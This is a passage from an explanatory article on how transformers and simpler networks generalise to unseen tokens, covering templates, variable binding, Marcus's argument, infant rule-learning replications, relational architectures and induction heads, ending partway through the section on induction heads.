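# How transformers generalise to unseen tokens: abstract patterns, copying and variable binding

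## What it means for a transformer to handle a token it has not seen

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well over a very large body of text. Good predictions on familiar sentences are weak evidence that the network has learned a rule, because learned associations specific to particular words could produce the same predictions. To tell the two apart, researchers test the network on a pattern filled with items it has never seen in that pattern, or has never seen at all.

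Suppose a model reads "bem zog bem", then "tik lup tik", then "ras fen", and has to supply the next word. A human reader will probably say "ras", because the last word of each earlier group repeats the first. The reader can see this pattern without considering how the words sound, how they are spelled, or what usually comes after "fen". To answer, though, the reader must also remember that the last group began with "ras". A model might recognise the pattern and still fail to produce that word.

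### Templates, variables and bindings

The pattern in the example is the template ABA. A template is a string with slots, and it fixes which positions hold the same token but not which token that is. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) define templates exactly, as strings that mix ordinary tokens with "wildcards". A string matches a template if replacing each wildcard with a token produces that string. Different wildcards must receive different tokens, and no wildcard may receive a token already in the template. In their example, QQRST matches the template ααβST. QQQST does not, because α and β would both be Q, and QQSST does not, because β would be S, which is already in the template. By the same definition, "bem bem bem" does not match ABA.

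A variable is a slot of this kind, or a name in a program, that any token may fill. In the program line "print(a)", the name "a" is a variable. A binding is the temporary link between a variable and its value within one input. While the model reads "tik lup tik", A stands for "tik", and two words later A stands for "ras". The weights of a transformer do not change while it reads, so it has to hold the binding in the activity that the input produces.

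### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, write out the whole computation in a few lines. Without the steps that rescale the vectors, it is:

Y₀ = XE

Yᵢ₊₁ = Yᵢ + Aᵢ + MLPᵢ(Yᵢ + Aᵢ)

next-token probabilities = softmax(YEᵀ), with Y taken after the last layer

X records which token stands at each position, and E holds one embedding for each vocabulary item. The middle line describes a layer. Aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds both outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. At the end, the model scores the final vector against one vector per vocabulary item, the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the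 models that Lazić and colleagues train, and in Google's Gemma 3, the embedding and unembedding are "tied", meaning they are the same numbers. Other models keep two separate sets.

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. To determine where to read from, a head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key fits the query, the more weight its position gets. To determine what to move, the head computes a value vector at each position, takes the weighted sum and passes it through an output matrix, then adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, a head at "fen" that puts almost all its weight on the preceding position is reading from the right place. Whether the model then answers "ras" depends on whether the value and output matrices preserve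 what distinguishes "ras" from every other token. The head uses the same matrices for all tokens, with no separate weights for "ras", which matters for an old argument about neural networks.

### What papers mean by "unseen"

The literature uses "unseen" for at least three different situations, and results about one are often cited as if they applied to the others.

An untrained token is a vocabulary item that never occurred in training. The model never learned to read it, and because it was never the correct output, training could only lower its probability. Users almost never send a language model such a token, but developers do encounter them. Lazić and colleagues note that Gemma 3 includes 99 tokens that its makers deliberately left unused so that others could give them a meaning in later training. To handle an untrained token, the model must do something sensible with a vector that training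 never fitted to any use, and it may also have to output a token it has only learned to avoid.

It is much more common for a familiar token to appear in a new role, and users of language models often create this situation without noticing. For example, a programmer calls a variable "orange", or a logic puzzle has a character named Tuesday. The model has excellent vectors for these words. The difficulty is that it must use the role the text has just assigned to "orange" rather than what it has learned about oranges, which is still available but irrelevant.

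A new word can also be made of several familiar tokens. A language model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, will typically break an invented word such as "blicket" into pieces, perhaps "bl", "ick" and "et". Each piece appeared many times in the model's training data. The model has to treat the pieces as one unit, distinguish that unit from other words that share a piece with it, and reproduce the pieces in order. The same is true of an unusual surname or a product code, and very likely of some of the nonsense words in the example above.

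These differences limit what an experiment can show. A small model's failure on tokens held out of training does not imply that a commercial chatbot will fail on a new surname. Success with familiar letters in an unfamiliar arrangement is also no evidence that the same model could output a token it never saw. Boix-Adserà and colleagues test untrained tokens in the strict sense. If AA and BB are labelled +1 in the training data, and AB and BA are labelled −1, a model generalises by their definition only if it labels CC as +1 and CD as −1, although neither C nor D occurred in training.

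### Marcus's argument of 1998

The claim that neural networks cannot do this is older than the transformer. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, directed it at researchers who hoped to explain the mind by networks alone, without rules or variables. He criticised the two standard designs of the time, feedforward networks and simple recurrent networks. In a feedforward network, activity passes from input units through "hidden" units to output units. A simple recurrent network adds a layer that feeds the previous hidden state back in, which lets it process sequences. Marcus argued that such networks could not learn a rule from examples in a form that extends to arbitrary new items, though he did not deny that they could represent one if given the right weights.

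The argument depends on the idea of a training space. Each input is represented as a set of features, each of which is on or off. A new input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. For example, if the training inputs are 101 and 011, the input 111 is inside. An input is outside if any of its feature values never occurred in training.

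In one of his simulations, a network had to return ten-digit binary strings unchanged. With ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, it learned this easily when Marcus trained it on all 1,024 strings. He then trained it only on even numbers, so that the rightmost digit was always 0. When given a string of ten ones, the network returned nine ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of layers did not help. Marcus grants that this is a reasonable induction, since the last digit was never 1 in training, but he argues that people do not generalise that way. His evidence about people on this task came from informal testing of adults.

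In a second simulation, closer to language, Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". The network had one input unit and one output unit per word. When given "a blicket is a", it did not activate the output unit for "blicket". In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted no word strongly.

The reason lies in the learning rule, back-propagation, which changes the connection from a unit *a* to an output unit *j* by this amount:

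change = learning rate × error signal of *j* × activation of *a*

error signal of *j* = (target of *j* − output of *j*) × output of *j* × (1 − output of *j*)

If *a* is an input unit for a word that never occurs, its activation is always zero, so its connections never change. The error signal of output unit *j* does not involve any other output unit. What the "rose" unit learns about repeating the subject of the sentence is therefore stored only in the weights that feed it. Marcus calls this training independence. He writes that more examples of the same kind do not solve the problem, because a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and would still fail on the thousandth.

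Marcus also tested a familiar item in a new role. He first trained the network to return all ten-digit strings unchanged, including odd numbers, so it had ample experience with a final 1. He then trained it to reverse strings, using only even numbers, and it did not extend reversal to odd ones. He concluded that generalisation depends on the training space for the particular function, and that experience with an item in another function does not carry over. This claim is broader than the one about untrained tokens but less secure, because the evidence for it is a handful of simulations with very small networks. He left open whether networks generalise to new combinations of familiar features, noting that they sometimes do and sometimes do not.

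Marcus limits his criticism to models in which each connection weight trains independently. The embedding of an untrained token nearly fits this description, at least when embedding and unembedding are separate. On the output side, the softmax makes each token's probability depend on all the others, but if a token is never the right answer, training only pushes its probability down. The attention matrices do not fit the description at all, because the model uses the same matrices for every token, so training on "rose" also affects how it handles "blicket". Boix-Adserà and colleagues accept the criticism for fully connected networks, where they can prove it, and reject it for transformers that only have to label a pattern. For transformers that have to output the new symbol, they find that much of the difficulty remains.

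### The infant experiment and its replications

Marcus's paper mentions a forthcoming experiment with seven-month-old infants, which was published in 1999 and became much better known than the simulations. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes the design. Infants listened to a short stream of three-syllable groups. For some infants every group followed ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li"), and for others ABB ("ga ti ti", "li na na"). After about two minutes of this familiarisation, each infant heard groups made entirely of new syllables, half of them ABA ("wo fe wo") and half ABB ("wo fe fe"). The researchers measured how long the infant kept looking towards the loudspeaker that played each group.

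Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer, by about 40 per cent on average, when the pattern differed from the one they had grown used to. A second experiment removed an accidental regularity in the consonants, which infants might have learned instead of the rule. A third compared AAB with ABB, so that infants could not succeed just by noticing an immediate repetition. Both gave the same result. The experimenters reasoned that statistics about which syllable follows which could not explain it, because the infants had no such statistics for the test syllables. They argued that infants must store the syllables in something like variables X, Y and Z and learn that X equals Z. A simple recurrent network failed the same test.

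McClelland and Plaut replied that the findings had no bearing on whether infants learn abstract rules, and described several ways in which statistical learning might produce the same looking times. Others built networks to demonstrate this. Alhama and Zuidema review ten of them. One, by Negishi, coded syllables by continuous quantities such as vowel height and showed larger errors on the inconsistent groups. Marcus answered that a unit that can take any value already works like a variable. Twenty years on, Alhama and Zuidema still considered it an open question what a network needs in order to generalise.

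The infant result is now in serious doubt. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. Looking times averaged 6.60 seconds for inconsistent groups and 6.52 for consistent ones, which gave moderate evidence of no effect. They suggest that the synthetic English syllables may have been too strange for Dutch infants to get used to in two minutes. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) makes that explanation look less likely. It tested rule learning in 30 laboratories, using new syllables designed to suit infants from many language backgrounds. Visser and colleagues report strong evidence for a null effect in 650 infants aged five to twelve months, and 30 of their 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. An earlier meta-analysis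 of 91 studies had found a small average effect, but according to Geambașu and colleagues it also found signs of publication bias.

It would therefore be unwise to present seven-month-olds as a standard that neural networks fail to reach. This does not affect the argument about training independence, which follows from the learning equations and does not depend on infant data. Researchers have also continued to use the experimental design since its first result, and now test language models on ABA and ABB sequences.

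### Patching and ablation

The dispute with McClelland and Plaut was about what behaviour can reveal. Looking times do not show how an infant tells two patterns apart, just as correct answers do not show how a language model reached them. But researchers can interfere with a transformer's computation while it runs.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies the internal state from one place in the donor run to the same place in the receiving run. Suppose the receiving run is the example from the beginning, where the answer is "ras", and the donor run is "bem zog zog", "tik lup lup", "mip dov", where the pattern is ABB and the answer is "dov". The researcher copies the residual stream at the last word, after some middle layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now answers "dov", the copied state already contained that particular word. If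 it answers "fen", the state contained a more abstract instruction to repeat the second word, which the later layers then applied to the words in the receiving run. If it still answers "ras", the copied state made no difference, or information from elsewhere overrode it.

A change in the answer shows that this state, in this place, is enough to cause the change for these inputs. The model may still have other routes to the same answer, and the change does not establish what the state contained. The answer "fen" fits both "repeat the second word" and "copy the most recent word", and only tests on further pairs of inputs can distinguish them. Mixing two runs may also create a state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the model's response may not show much about how it normally works.

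In ablation, the researcher instead replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model can still do the task. If the model can no longer handle ABA patterns but keeps its other abilities, it needs that head for ABA patterns. If everything gets worse, the head may be important in general. If nothing gets worse, the model may still use the head, because another head may supply the same information. Researchers then have to remove several heads together to see an effect. The choice of replacement can also affect the result, because later layers may never have received zeros from that head in training. If performance drops with zeros but not with the average, the zeros probably caused the drop.

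## How attention recognises that two tokens are the same

To tell that "tik lup tik" follows ABA, a network has to detect that the first and last words match, and it has to do so in a way that also works for "ras fen ras". A small table is enough to record the matches. It has one row and one column for each position, with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 elsewhere. These are the tables for three strings:

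```
AAB        CCD        ABA
1 1 0      1 1 0      1 0 1
1 1 0      1 1 0      0 1 0
0 0 1      0 0 1      1 0 1
```

AAB and CCD have the same table although they share no tokens, and ABA has a different one. In the notation used earlier for the transformer, the table is XXᵀ. Each row of X represents one position and is "one-hot", with a 1 in the column for that position's token and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two rows is therefore 1 if the positions hold the same token and 0 otherwise. Renaming the tokens reorders the columns of X but leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so the table shows which positions hold the same token but not which token they hold.

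An attention head comes close to computing this table anyway. Its score for a pair of positions is eᵢMeⱼᵀ, where eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and M is the product of the key and query matrices. If M were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, the score would be the dot product of the two vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this product is large when both positions hold the same token and close to zero when they hold different ones. This also holds for a token that never appeared in training, provided its embedding is still distinct from the rest. But M need not be the identity, and a network could also get the training answers right by memorising which tokens go with which label.

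### Template tasks and the theorem

Boix-Adserà and colleagues ask when training leads a transformer to use repetition instead of memorising. Their main theorem is about regression tasks, in which the network only has to output a number that labels each template. For example, the program "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label +1, and the same program ending in "print(β)" has −1. To create a training example, one draws a template and an injective substitution map, which assigns a different token to each wildcard, then attaches the template's label, possibly with some noise.

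A network "generalises on unseen symbols" if, for any string that matches one of the templates, its squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition is demanding because the bound must hold for every matching string, including those made entirely of untrained tokens, and not just on average over typical strings.

The theorem also needs a measure of how varied the training tokens are. The data diversity ρ is the smallest value, over all templates *z* and all tokens *t*, of

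1 / (probability that *t* fills one of the wildcards of *z*)

If a template has two wildcards and the map draws their tokens evenly from 1,000, each token appears in 2 of every 1,000 examples, and ρ is 500. If half the examples of even one template use the variable name "x", ρ is at most 2, however many other names occur.

For *n* training examples, the theorem states that

|prediction − label| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

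with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). The constants C and c depend on the templates, the noise and the network's settings. The first term shrinks as examples accumulate. The second shrinks only if the tokens become more varied, and halving it takes four times the diversity. A million examples that reuse the same ten variable names would leave the second term where it was. The bound is an upper limit, so a network may do better than this, but the theorem does not promise that it will.

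The network in the proof is much simpler than a language model. It has one layer, and its width goes to infinity. Training changes only the final layer, so the embeddings, attention matrices and MLP keep their random starting values. Boix-Adserà and colleagues chose a cosine as the MLP's activation function for convenience, and they conjecture that most functions other than polynomials would work. The proof also requires a finite number of templates that all end in the same marker token and are disjoint, meaning that no string matches two of them. For example, the templates αβ and αT, where T is an ordinary token, are not disjoint, because QT matches both.

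The theorem therefore shows that a random attention layer provides enough information about repetition for a trained final layer to use, whichever disjoint templates define the task. It does not give a value for C, so we cannot use it to predict how much data a particular model needs. It also assumes frozen embeddings, so it does not cover how training might change the vectors of tokens that never occur in the training data.

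### The same/different task worked through

The simplest template task has the templates αα, with label +1, and αβ, with label −1. When only the final layer learns, the network's output for a new string *x* is a weighted sum over the training strings:

prediction(*x*) = Σ cᵢ K(xᵢ, *x*)

The kernel K measures how similar two strings look to the frozen part of the network, and training sets the coefficients cᵢ. When the data are diverse, most pairs of strings have no token in common, so their similarity can depend only on which templates they follow. A two-by-two matrix then holds everything that matters:

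```
N  =  K(AA, BB)   K(AA, BC)
      K(BC, AA)   K(AB, CD)
```

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. With one-hot inputs, the network's kernel depends only on the number of positions at which two strings hold the same token. That number is zero for every pair in N, so all four entries equal the same value, κ(0), and N is singular. Suppose κ(0) is 0.5 (the numbers in this example are made up). The test strings CC and CD then both have similarity 0.5 to nearly every training string. The network gives CC and CD the same output, whatever the coefficients are.

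Attention makes the entries differ. For example, a head at the end of the string could attend equally to both positions and output the average of their vectors. If each embedding has length 1, the average for AA is A, which has length 1. The average for AB is half of A plus half of B, and its length is about 0.71 because the two are nearly perpendicular. The MLP that follows can respond to this length, which is the same for CC as for AA.

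Suppose, then, that K(AA, BB) is 0.8, K(AA, BC) is 0.4 and K(AB, CD) is 0.6. Let *u* be the sum of the coefficients on all "same" training strings and *v* the sum on all "different" ones. To label CC and CD correctly, the network needs

0.8*u* + 0.4*v* = +1

0.4*u* + 0.6*v* = −1

and *u* = 3.125 with *v* = −3.75 satisfies both. If the entries were instead 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50, N would be almost singular. A solution would still exist, but it would be *u* = 100 and *v* = −102, and the output for CC would be the small difference between 52 and 51. A few training strings that happened to share a token with the test string could easily upset it. This is why the amount of data a network needs depends on how far N is from singular. Most of the proof consists of showing that, for attention, N is almost never singular for any set of disjoint templates.

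### Why a fully connected network fails

The kernel argument applies when only the final layer is trained. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a separate proof, based on symmetry, for fully connected networks in which every weight is trained.

If a network has one input unit for each token at each position, and the tokens C and D never appear in training, its output for the string CC must equal its output for CD when averaged over random starting weights. Swapping the second-position units for C and D turns CC into CD but leaves every training string unchanged, because neither unit is active in training. The starting weights come from the same distribution for every unit, so the swapped network is exactly as likely a starting point as the original, and both then go through identical training.

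An individual network may give the two strings different outputs, but only by chance. If the average output is the same for both, the expected squared error on at least one of them is no smaller than a quarter of the squared difference between their labels. With labels +1 and −1, this lower bound is 1, the same error a network would have if it always output 0.

More data, more layers or longer training do not change the result, which holds for the Adam optimiser as well as ordinary gradient descent. It assumes that the templates contain only wildcards and that enough tokens are absent from training to fill a template. Suitable weights exist, since a large enough fully connected network can approximate any such function, but training does not find them. Marcus based his conclusion on simulations and an argument about single connections, and the symmetry proof extends it to the whole trained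 network.

### How much data a real transformer needs

Theory leaves open whether a transformer of ordinary size, with all its weights trained, does this with a reasonable amount of data. In the main experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues train a two-layer transformer with 16 heads per layer on *n* examples whose tokens come from an alphabet of *n*, and test it on a separate alphabet of 100. On the task with the two short programs, the transformer generalises to variable names it never saw, but needs what they describe as a very large number of examples for such a simple task. With a badly chosen learning rate, it reaches near-zero training error but still does poorly on new symbols. When they train only the final layer, as in the theorem, the network still generalises but needs more examples and more passes through them.

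The alphabet in these experiments grows with the number of examples, so the results cannot separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of more varied tokens, which the theorem treats as two distinct terms. The researchers also chose the best of 1,000 passes by checking performance on a validation set that contained unseen symbols. Someone who did not know that new symbols were coming would have had no reason to choose that way, and might have ended up with a worse network.

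The proof suggests a remedy. If training is slow because N is close to singular, it should help to give the network easier access to the table of matches. Boix-Adserà and colleagues do this by adding one trainable number *a* to each head and replacing the matrix M with M + *a*I, where I is the identity matrix. The head's scores then become

XMXᵀ + *a*XXᵀ

where X now holds the embeddings of the tokens in the string. The second part is approximately the table of matches, and each head learns how much of it to use. On several template tasks this cuts the data the transformer needs by about a factor of ten. One of them is a majority task, in which the network has to determine whether the first token of a string also fills most of the remaining positions.

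Pretraining may have a similar effect without the extra number. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 further to distinguish αβα from αββ. The pretrained model reached a lower test error than the same architecture starting from random weights. In some of its heads, the query-key matrix already had an unusually strong diagonal, which is what adding *a*I would produce. They suggest that these diagonals might explain the advantage, but pretraining changes much else in a model, and the comparison does not isolate the diagonals' effect. The test symbols were presumably also familiar to GPT-2. If so, this experiment tested familiar tokens in a new role, not entirely new tokens like those the small transformers faced.

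They also trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text, with and without the modification. The modification reduced perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 64.00 to 60.46 on the smaller dataset, Wikitext-2, and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger, Wikitext-103. The modified models had two extra parameters per head, 288 in a network of 117 million. The second adds a multiple of the identity to the value-output product and is meant to help with copying, so the gain cannot be credited to *a*I alone. The gain was also smaller on the larger dataset, under 3 per cent compared with more than 5, which would fit the idea that a model with enough text learns much of this without the modification.

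### Simple networks that do learn equality

Several researchers have nonetheless trained fully connected networks to learn "same" and "different" for new symbols. The best-known demonstration is *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* by Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020). They accept Marcus's argument for networks in which each input unit stands for one object or one yes-or-no property, but they attribute the failure to that way of coding the input. Their own networks receive a random vector for each object, so every input unit is active for every object, including new ones.

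With such vectors, a solution is easy to write down. For two objects *a* and *b* with two numbers each, the hidden units compute the positive parts of a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁, a₂ − b₂ and b₂ − a₂, and the output unit adds them up:

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

The sum is zero if the objects are identical and positive otherwise. The weights apply to coordinates rather than to particular objects, so they work for any vector. Geiger and colleagues found that training also reaches a general solution. A network with ten numbers per object and one hidden layer of 100 units was nearly perfect on new vectors after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. Its training data were about as diverse as possible, since it never saw the same input twice. The published curves show the best of many settings, so they are better evidence that training can reach a general solution than that it does so reliably.

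Geiger and colleagues also tested the ABA pattern from the infant experiment with a recurrent network trained only on correct sequences. An ordinary recurrent network chooses its output from a fixed list of known items, so it could never choose a new one. They therefore had the network output a vector, and took the object with the nearest vector as its answer. It learned to complete ABA with new objects, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, long after it had mastered the training set. The vectors in the reported result had two dimensions, and 20 training objects probably cover a plane fairly well, so many of the new objects must have been close to familiar ones.

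In a harder task, the network must judge whether two pairs show the same relation, so AA matches BB, and AB matches CD. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to learn this. But when Geiger and colleagues took a network that had learned plain equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results, it scored above chance without further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. They connected the three copies by hand, so the experiment does not show how a network could learn this arrangement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a network trained on this task can nonetheless faithfully implement the three-step algorithm. The steps become visible only after a change of coordinates, because the network spreads each intermediate result over many units.

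*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) explains why some fully connected networks learn equality from very little data while others need a great deal. Tong and Pehlevan train a network with one hidden layer on pairs drawn from only L random vectors, then test it on pairs of new vectors. They vary the "richness" of learning, which is how much the hidden layer changes during training. At the "lazy" extreme, the layer hardly changes, and the network relies on whatever its random hidden units compute.

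A rich network learns a particular arrangement of weights. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first object and another for the second. In units that count as evidence for "different", the two sets become exact opposites, so the unit computes **w**·(z₁ − z₂), which is zero whenever the objects are the same. In units that count as evidence for "same", the two sets become equal. The "different" units also acquire larger output weights, so that they prevail whenever they are active. Using an approximation of the learning process, Tong and Pehlevan estimate the accuracy on new objects as

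½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and L is at least 3. With five training objects this gives about 97 per cent, and the number of dimensions *d* does not appear in the formula. Their simulations agree with it closely. For a lazy network, by contrast, they prove an error bound that shrinks as exp(−L/d²). To keep the error low by this bound, one needs four times as many objects whenever the number of dimensions doubles, and the simulations follow the same trend.

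Rich learning also helped on images of random bit patterns and of shapes made from five squares. The advantage did not fully carry over to photographs, where the network had to judge whether two pictures showed the same kind of thing. The richest network did worst on these, perhaps because it overfitted. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have often failed to learn the same-different relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that they can learn it after meta-learning, which optimises a network's starting weights across many related tasks before it learns any one of them.

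### What turns on the input code

The impossibility proof is compatible with these successes. The network in the proof fails because it has separate, unrelated weights for "C in first position" and "C in second position", so nothing links the two occurrences of C. One-hot coding alone does not cause this failure, since Tong and Pehlevan's set-up, as they point out, is equivalent without noise to one-hot inputs followed by a fixed embedding matrix. An embedding matrix shared by both positions links the two occurrences, because C enters as the same vector each time. It also blocks the swap on which the proof depends, since one can no longer exchange C for D in the second position without also changing the first.

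A transformer always has a shared embedding matrix. The difference Boix-Adserà and colleagues find between transformers that succeed and fully connected networks that fail therefore comes partly from the input code and only partly from attention. Attention still has an advantage, because the theorem about transformers holds with a frozen attention layer and infinitely many dimensions, whereas a lazy fully connected network in that limit would, on Tong and Pehlevan's account, need more and more objects. But a fully connected network with a shared embedding and rich learning can solve this task without attention.

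Using random vectors arguably solves part of the problem in advance, because the modeller ensures that an object has exactly the same vector each time it appears. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they designed their objects that way because the original debate was about exact identity. They leave open how a network should treat two different views of one object. For a language model, the assumption is reasonable as long as the item is a single token, since the model looks up the same embedding each time. It is less reasonable for a word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, and there is no single vector to compare when "Blicket" at the start of a sentence and "blicket" in the middle are split into different pieces.

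### Building sameness into the architecture

Some researchers have built the mechanism into the architecture rather than relying on training to produce it. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). An encoder turns each image into a vector. A separate recurrent network, the controller, learns the rule without receiving these vectors. The controller writes its own labels, called keys, and a two-column memory stores each key next to the vector of the image that was present when the controller wrote it.

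When a new image arrives, the ESBN compares its vector *z* with all the stored vectors by dot product, as an attention head does, and uses the results to retrieve keys:

weights = softmax(stored vectors · *z*)

confidence = sigmoid(γ(stored vectors · *z*) + β)

retrieved = gate × Σ weight × (key, confidence)

Suppose the images follow ABA. The controller writes one key for the first image and another for the second. The third image matches the first, so the memory returns the first key with high confidence. From this, the controller can identify the third image as a repeat of the first, but it receives no other information about it. In effect, each comparison gives the controller one row of the table of matches. Since it never receives the images' content, it cannot memorise which images go with which answer.

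Webb and colleagues tested the ESBN with 100 images of written characters, withholding up to 98 of them from training. The four tasks were judging whether two images are the same or different; matching one pair to another that shows the same relation; finding the missing member of a set of three; and completing an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern from four choices. The ESBN scored at least 95 per cent on every task, however many images they withheld. In the most extreme case, it learned the same/different task from the only four problems that two images allow, and they tested it on 10,000 problems made from the other 98. It usually needed 100 to 200 training updates, whereas the alternatives needed thousands or more.

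Six other architectures, including a transformer, learned some of the tasks and generalised to some extent, but none generalised in the most extreme conditions. The transformer also became much worse when Webb and colleagues replaced the trained image encoder with a random one, while the ESBN did not. All the networks generalised considerably less well without a preprocessing step that rescales the vectors within each problem. Removing the confidence values made the ESBN worse on same/different and on matching pairs, but not on the other two tasks, where the network only needs to find the best match and not how good the match is.

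These experiments are not enough to support Webb and colleagues' conclusion that variable binding is a necessary component of human-like abstraction. Boix-Adserà and colleagues observe that all four tasks are regression template tasks. The missing-member task, for example, amounts to 144 templates. Their theorem implies that a wide enough transformer would learn all four tasks given enough data with enough variety. The ESBN needs far less data because it makes memorisation impossible. The networks also only had to choose among options, so the experiments did not test whether they could produce an item they had never produced before.

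The Abstractor applies the same idea to transformers. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, argue that ordinary attention mixes two kinds of information. The queries and keys compare objects, but the values then carry the objects' own features forward, so later layers receive both together. Their alternative, relational cross-attention, keeps the comparison and replaces the values:

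ordinary self-attention: softmax(QKᵀ) V, with Q, K and V all computed from the input

relational cross-attention: σ(QKᵀ) S, with Q and K computed from the input and S independent of its content

S contains one vector per position, called a symbol, which indicates where an object is but not what it is. The function σ can be softmax or something simpler. If the scores are exactly the table of matches and σ leaves them unchanged, the output at the third position of ABA is s₁ + s₃, as it is for CDC or any other string that follows the template. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), a review of such designs, treats the ESBN and the Abstractor as versions of the principle that only the relations between objects may pass to the next stage.

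The drawback of tying the symbols to positions is that an object's role often does not depend on its place in the sequence. Altabaa and colleagues therefore also try symbols for relative position, and symbols that the model selects based on the object. The last option lets some content back in, which they acknowledge weakens the separation.

One of their tests uses 64 random objects with a fixed ranking. The network trains on half of the 4,096 ordered pairs and must predict which object ranks higher in the pairs it has not seen. The Abstractor learned this, but a plain fully connected network did not. A relational network with symmetric comparisons also failed, as expected, because comparing A with B gave the same result as comparing B with A. All 64 objects can occur in training, so the test measures generalisation to new pairs of familiar objects and not to untrained objects. A second test,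 based on the card game SET, required determining whether three cards agree or all differ on each of four features, and the Abstractor clearly outperformed the other networks. Altabaa and colleagues also report that it needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn to sort objects, and that it brought smaller but consistent gains on mathematical problems.

The model for the mathematical problems has a second path that carries the content of the input, because relations alone do not determine the answer. Language also requires both, so *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) puts relational and ordinary heads side by side in every layer, a design called the Dual Attention Transformer. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses this design for language models that learn from limited text,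 with half or three quarters of the heads being ordinary. In the ABA example, a relational head could establish that the missing word must match the first one, but an ordinary head would still have to fetch "ras".

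## How induction heads continue a repeated sequence, and where they fail

Ordinary attention heads fetch earlier tokens whenever a text repeats itself. Suppose a document contains the product code "Kq Zv", with each half a single token, and "Kq" appears again several hundred words later. A language model will usually predict "Zv" next, even if "Zv" never followed "Kq" in its training data. With no stored association between the two, it must find the earlier "Kq" and copy the token after it.

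One attention layer is not enough to continue "Kq Zv ... Kq" with "Zv". At the second "Kq", a head can find the first "Kq" by comparing embeddings, but the vector at that position contains only "Kq". The vector for "Zv", one position later, doesn't yet record which token came before it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show that a one-layer transformer without MLPs can only combine statistics about particular tokens, such as how likely C is to follow B when A occurred earlier. They found that models with at least two attention layers develop a more general mechanism, which they named the induction head.

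### The two-head circuit

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from every position to the one before it. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes the process in three steps. First, the previous-token head stores at each position which token came before it. The induction head then attends to the token whose stored predecessor matches the current token. Finally, it raises the probability of predicting that token next.

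The matrices make it clear what each step requires. Let k and z be the embeddings of "Kq" and "Zv", written as rows. P is the product of the previous-token head's value and output matrices, and C is the same product for the induction head. M is the induction head's query-key matrix, and U is the unembedding. Without the rescaling steps, the residual stream at "Zv" after the previous-token head is

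z + kP

The position now holds both its own token and a record that "Kq" preceded it. At the second "Kq", the induction head gives this position the score

kM(z + kP)ᵀ = kMzᵀ + kMPᵀkᵀ

The last term is the match. The term before it should be close to zero, or the head would favour "Zv" regardless of what preceded it. If almost all the attention goes to this position, the head changes the next-token scores by

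(z + kP)CUᵀ

Here C must preserve z and discard kP, since otherwise the head would also raise the probability of "Kq".

Layers communicate only by adding to the residual stream and reading from it, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can multiply matrices from different layers together. Replacing k and z with the whole embedding matrix E gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every vocabulary item:

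matching: EMPᵀEᵀ

copying: ECUᵀ

For the circuit to work on any pair of tokens, the diagonal entry in every row of both tables must be the largest by a good margin. Suppose the matching position scores 10 and every other position scores 0. The match then receives 98 per cent of the attention in a context of 500 tokens, but only about 82 per cent in a context of 5,000. With a score of 5, it would receive only 23 per cent even in the shorter context.

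All tokens share M, P and C, so the training independence that Marcus described does not apply to these matrices. However, E and U hold a separate vector for each token, so the circuit may not work for a token whose vectors are untrained.

### The standard test for induction heads

Weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the repetition continued (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying).

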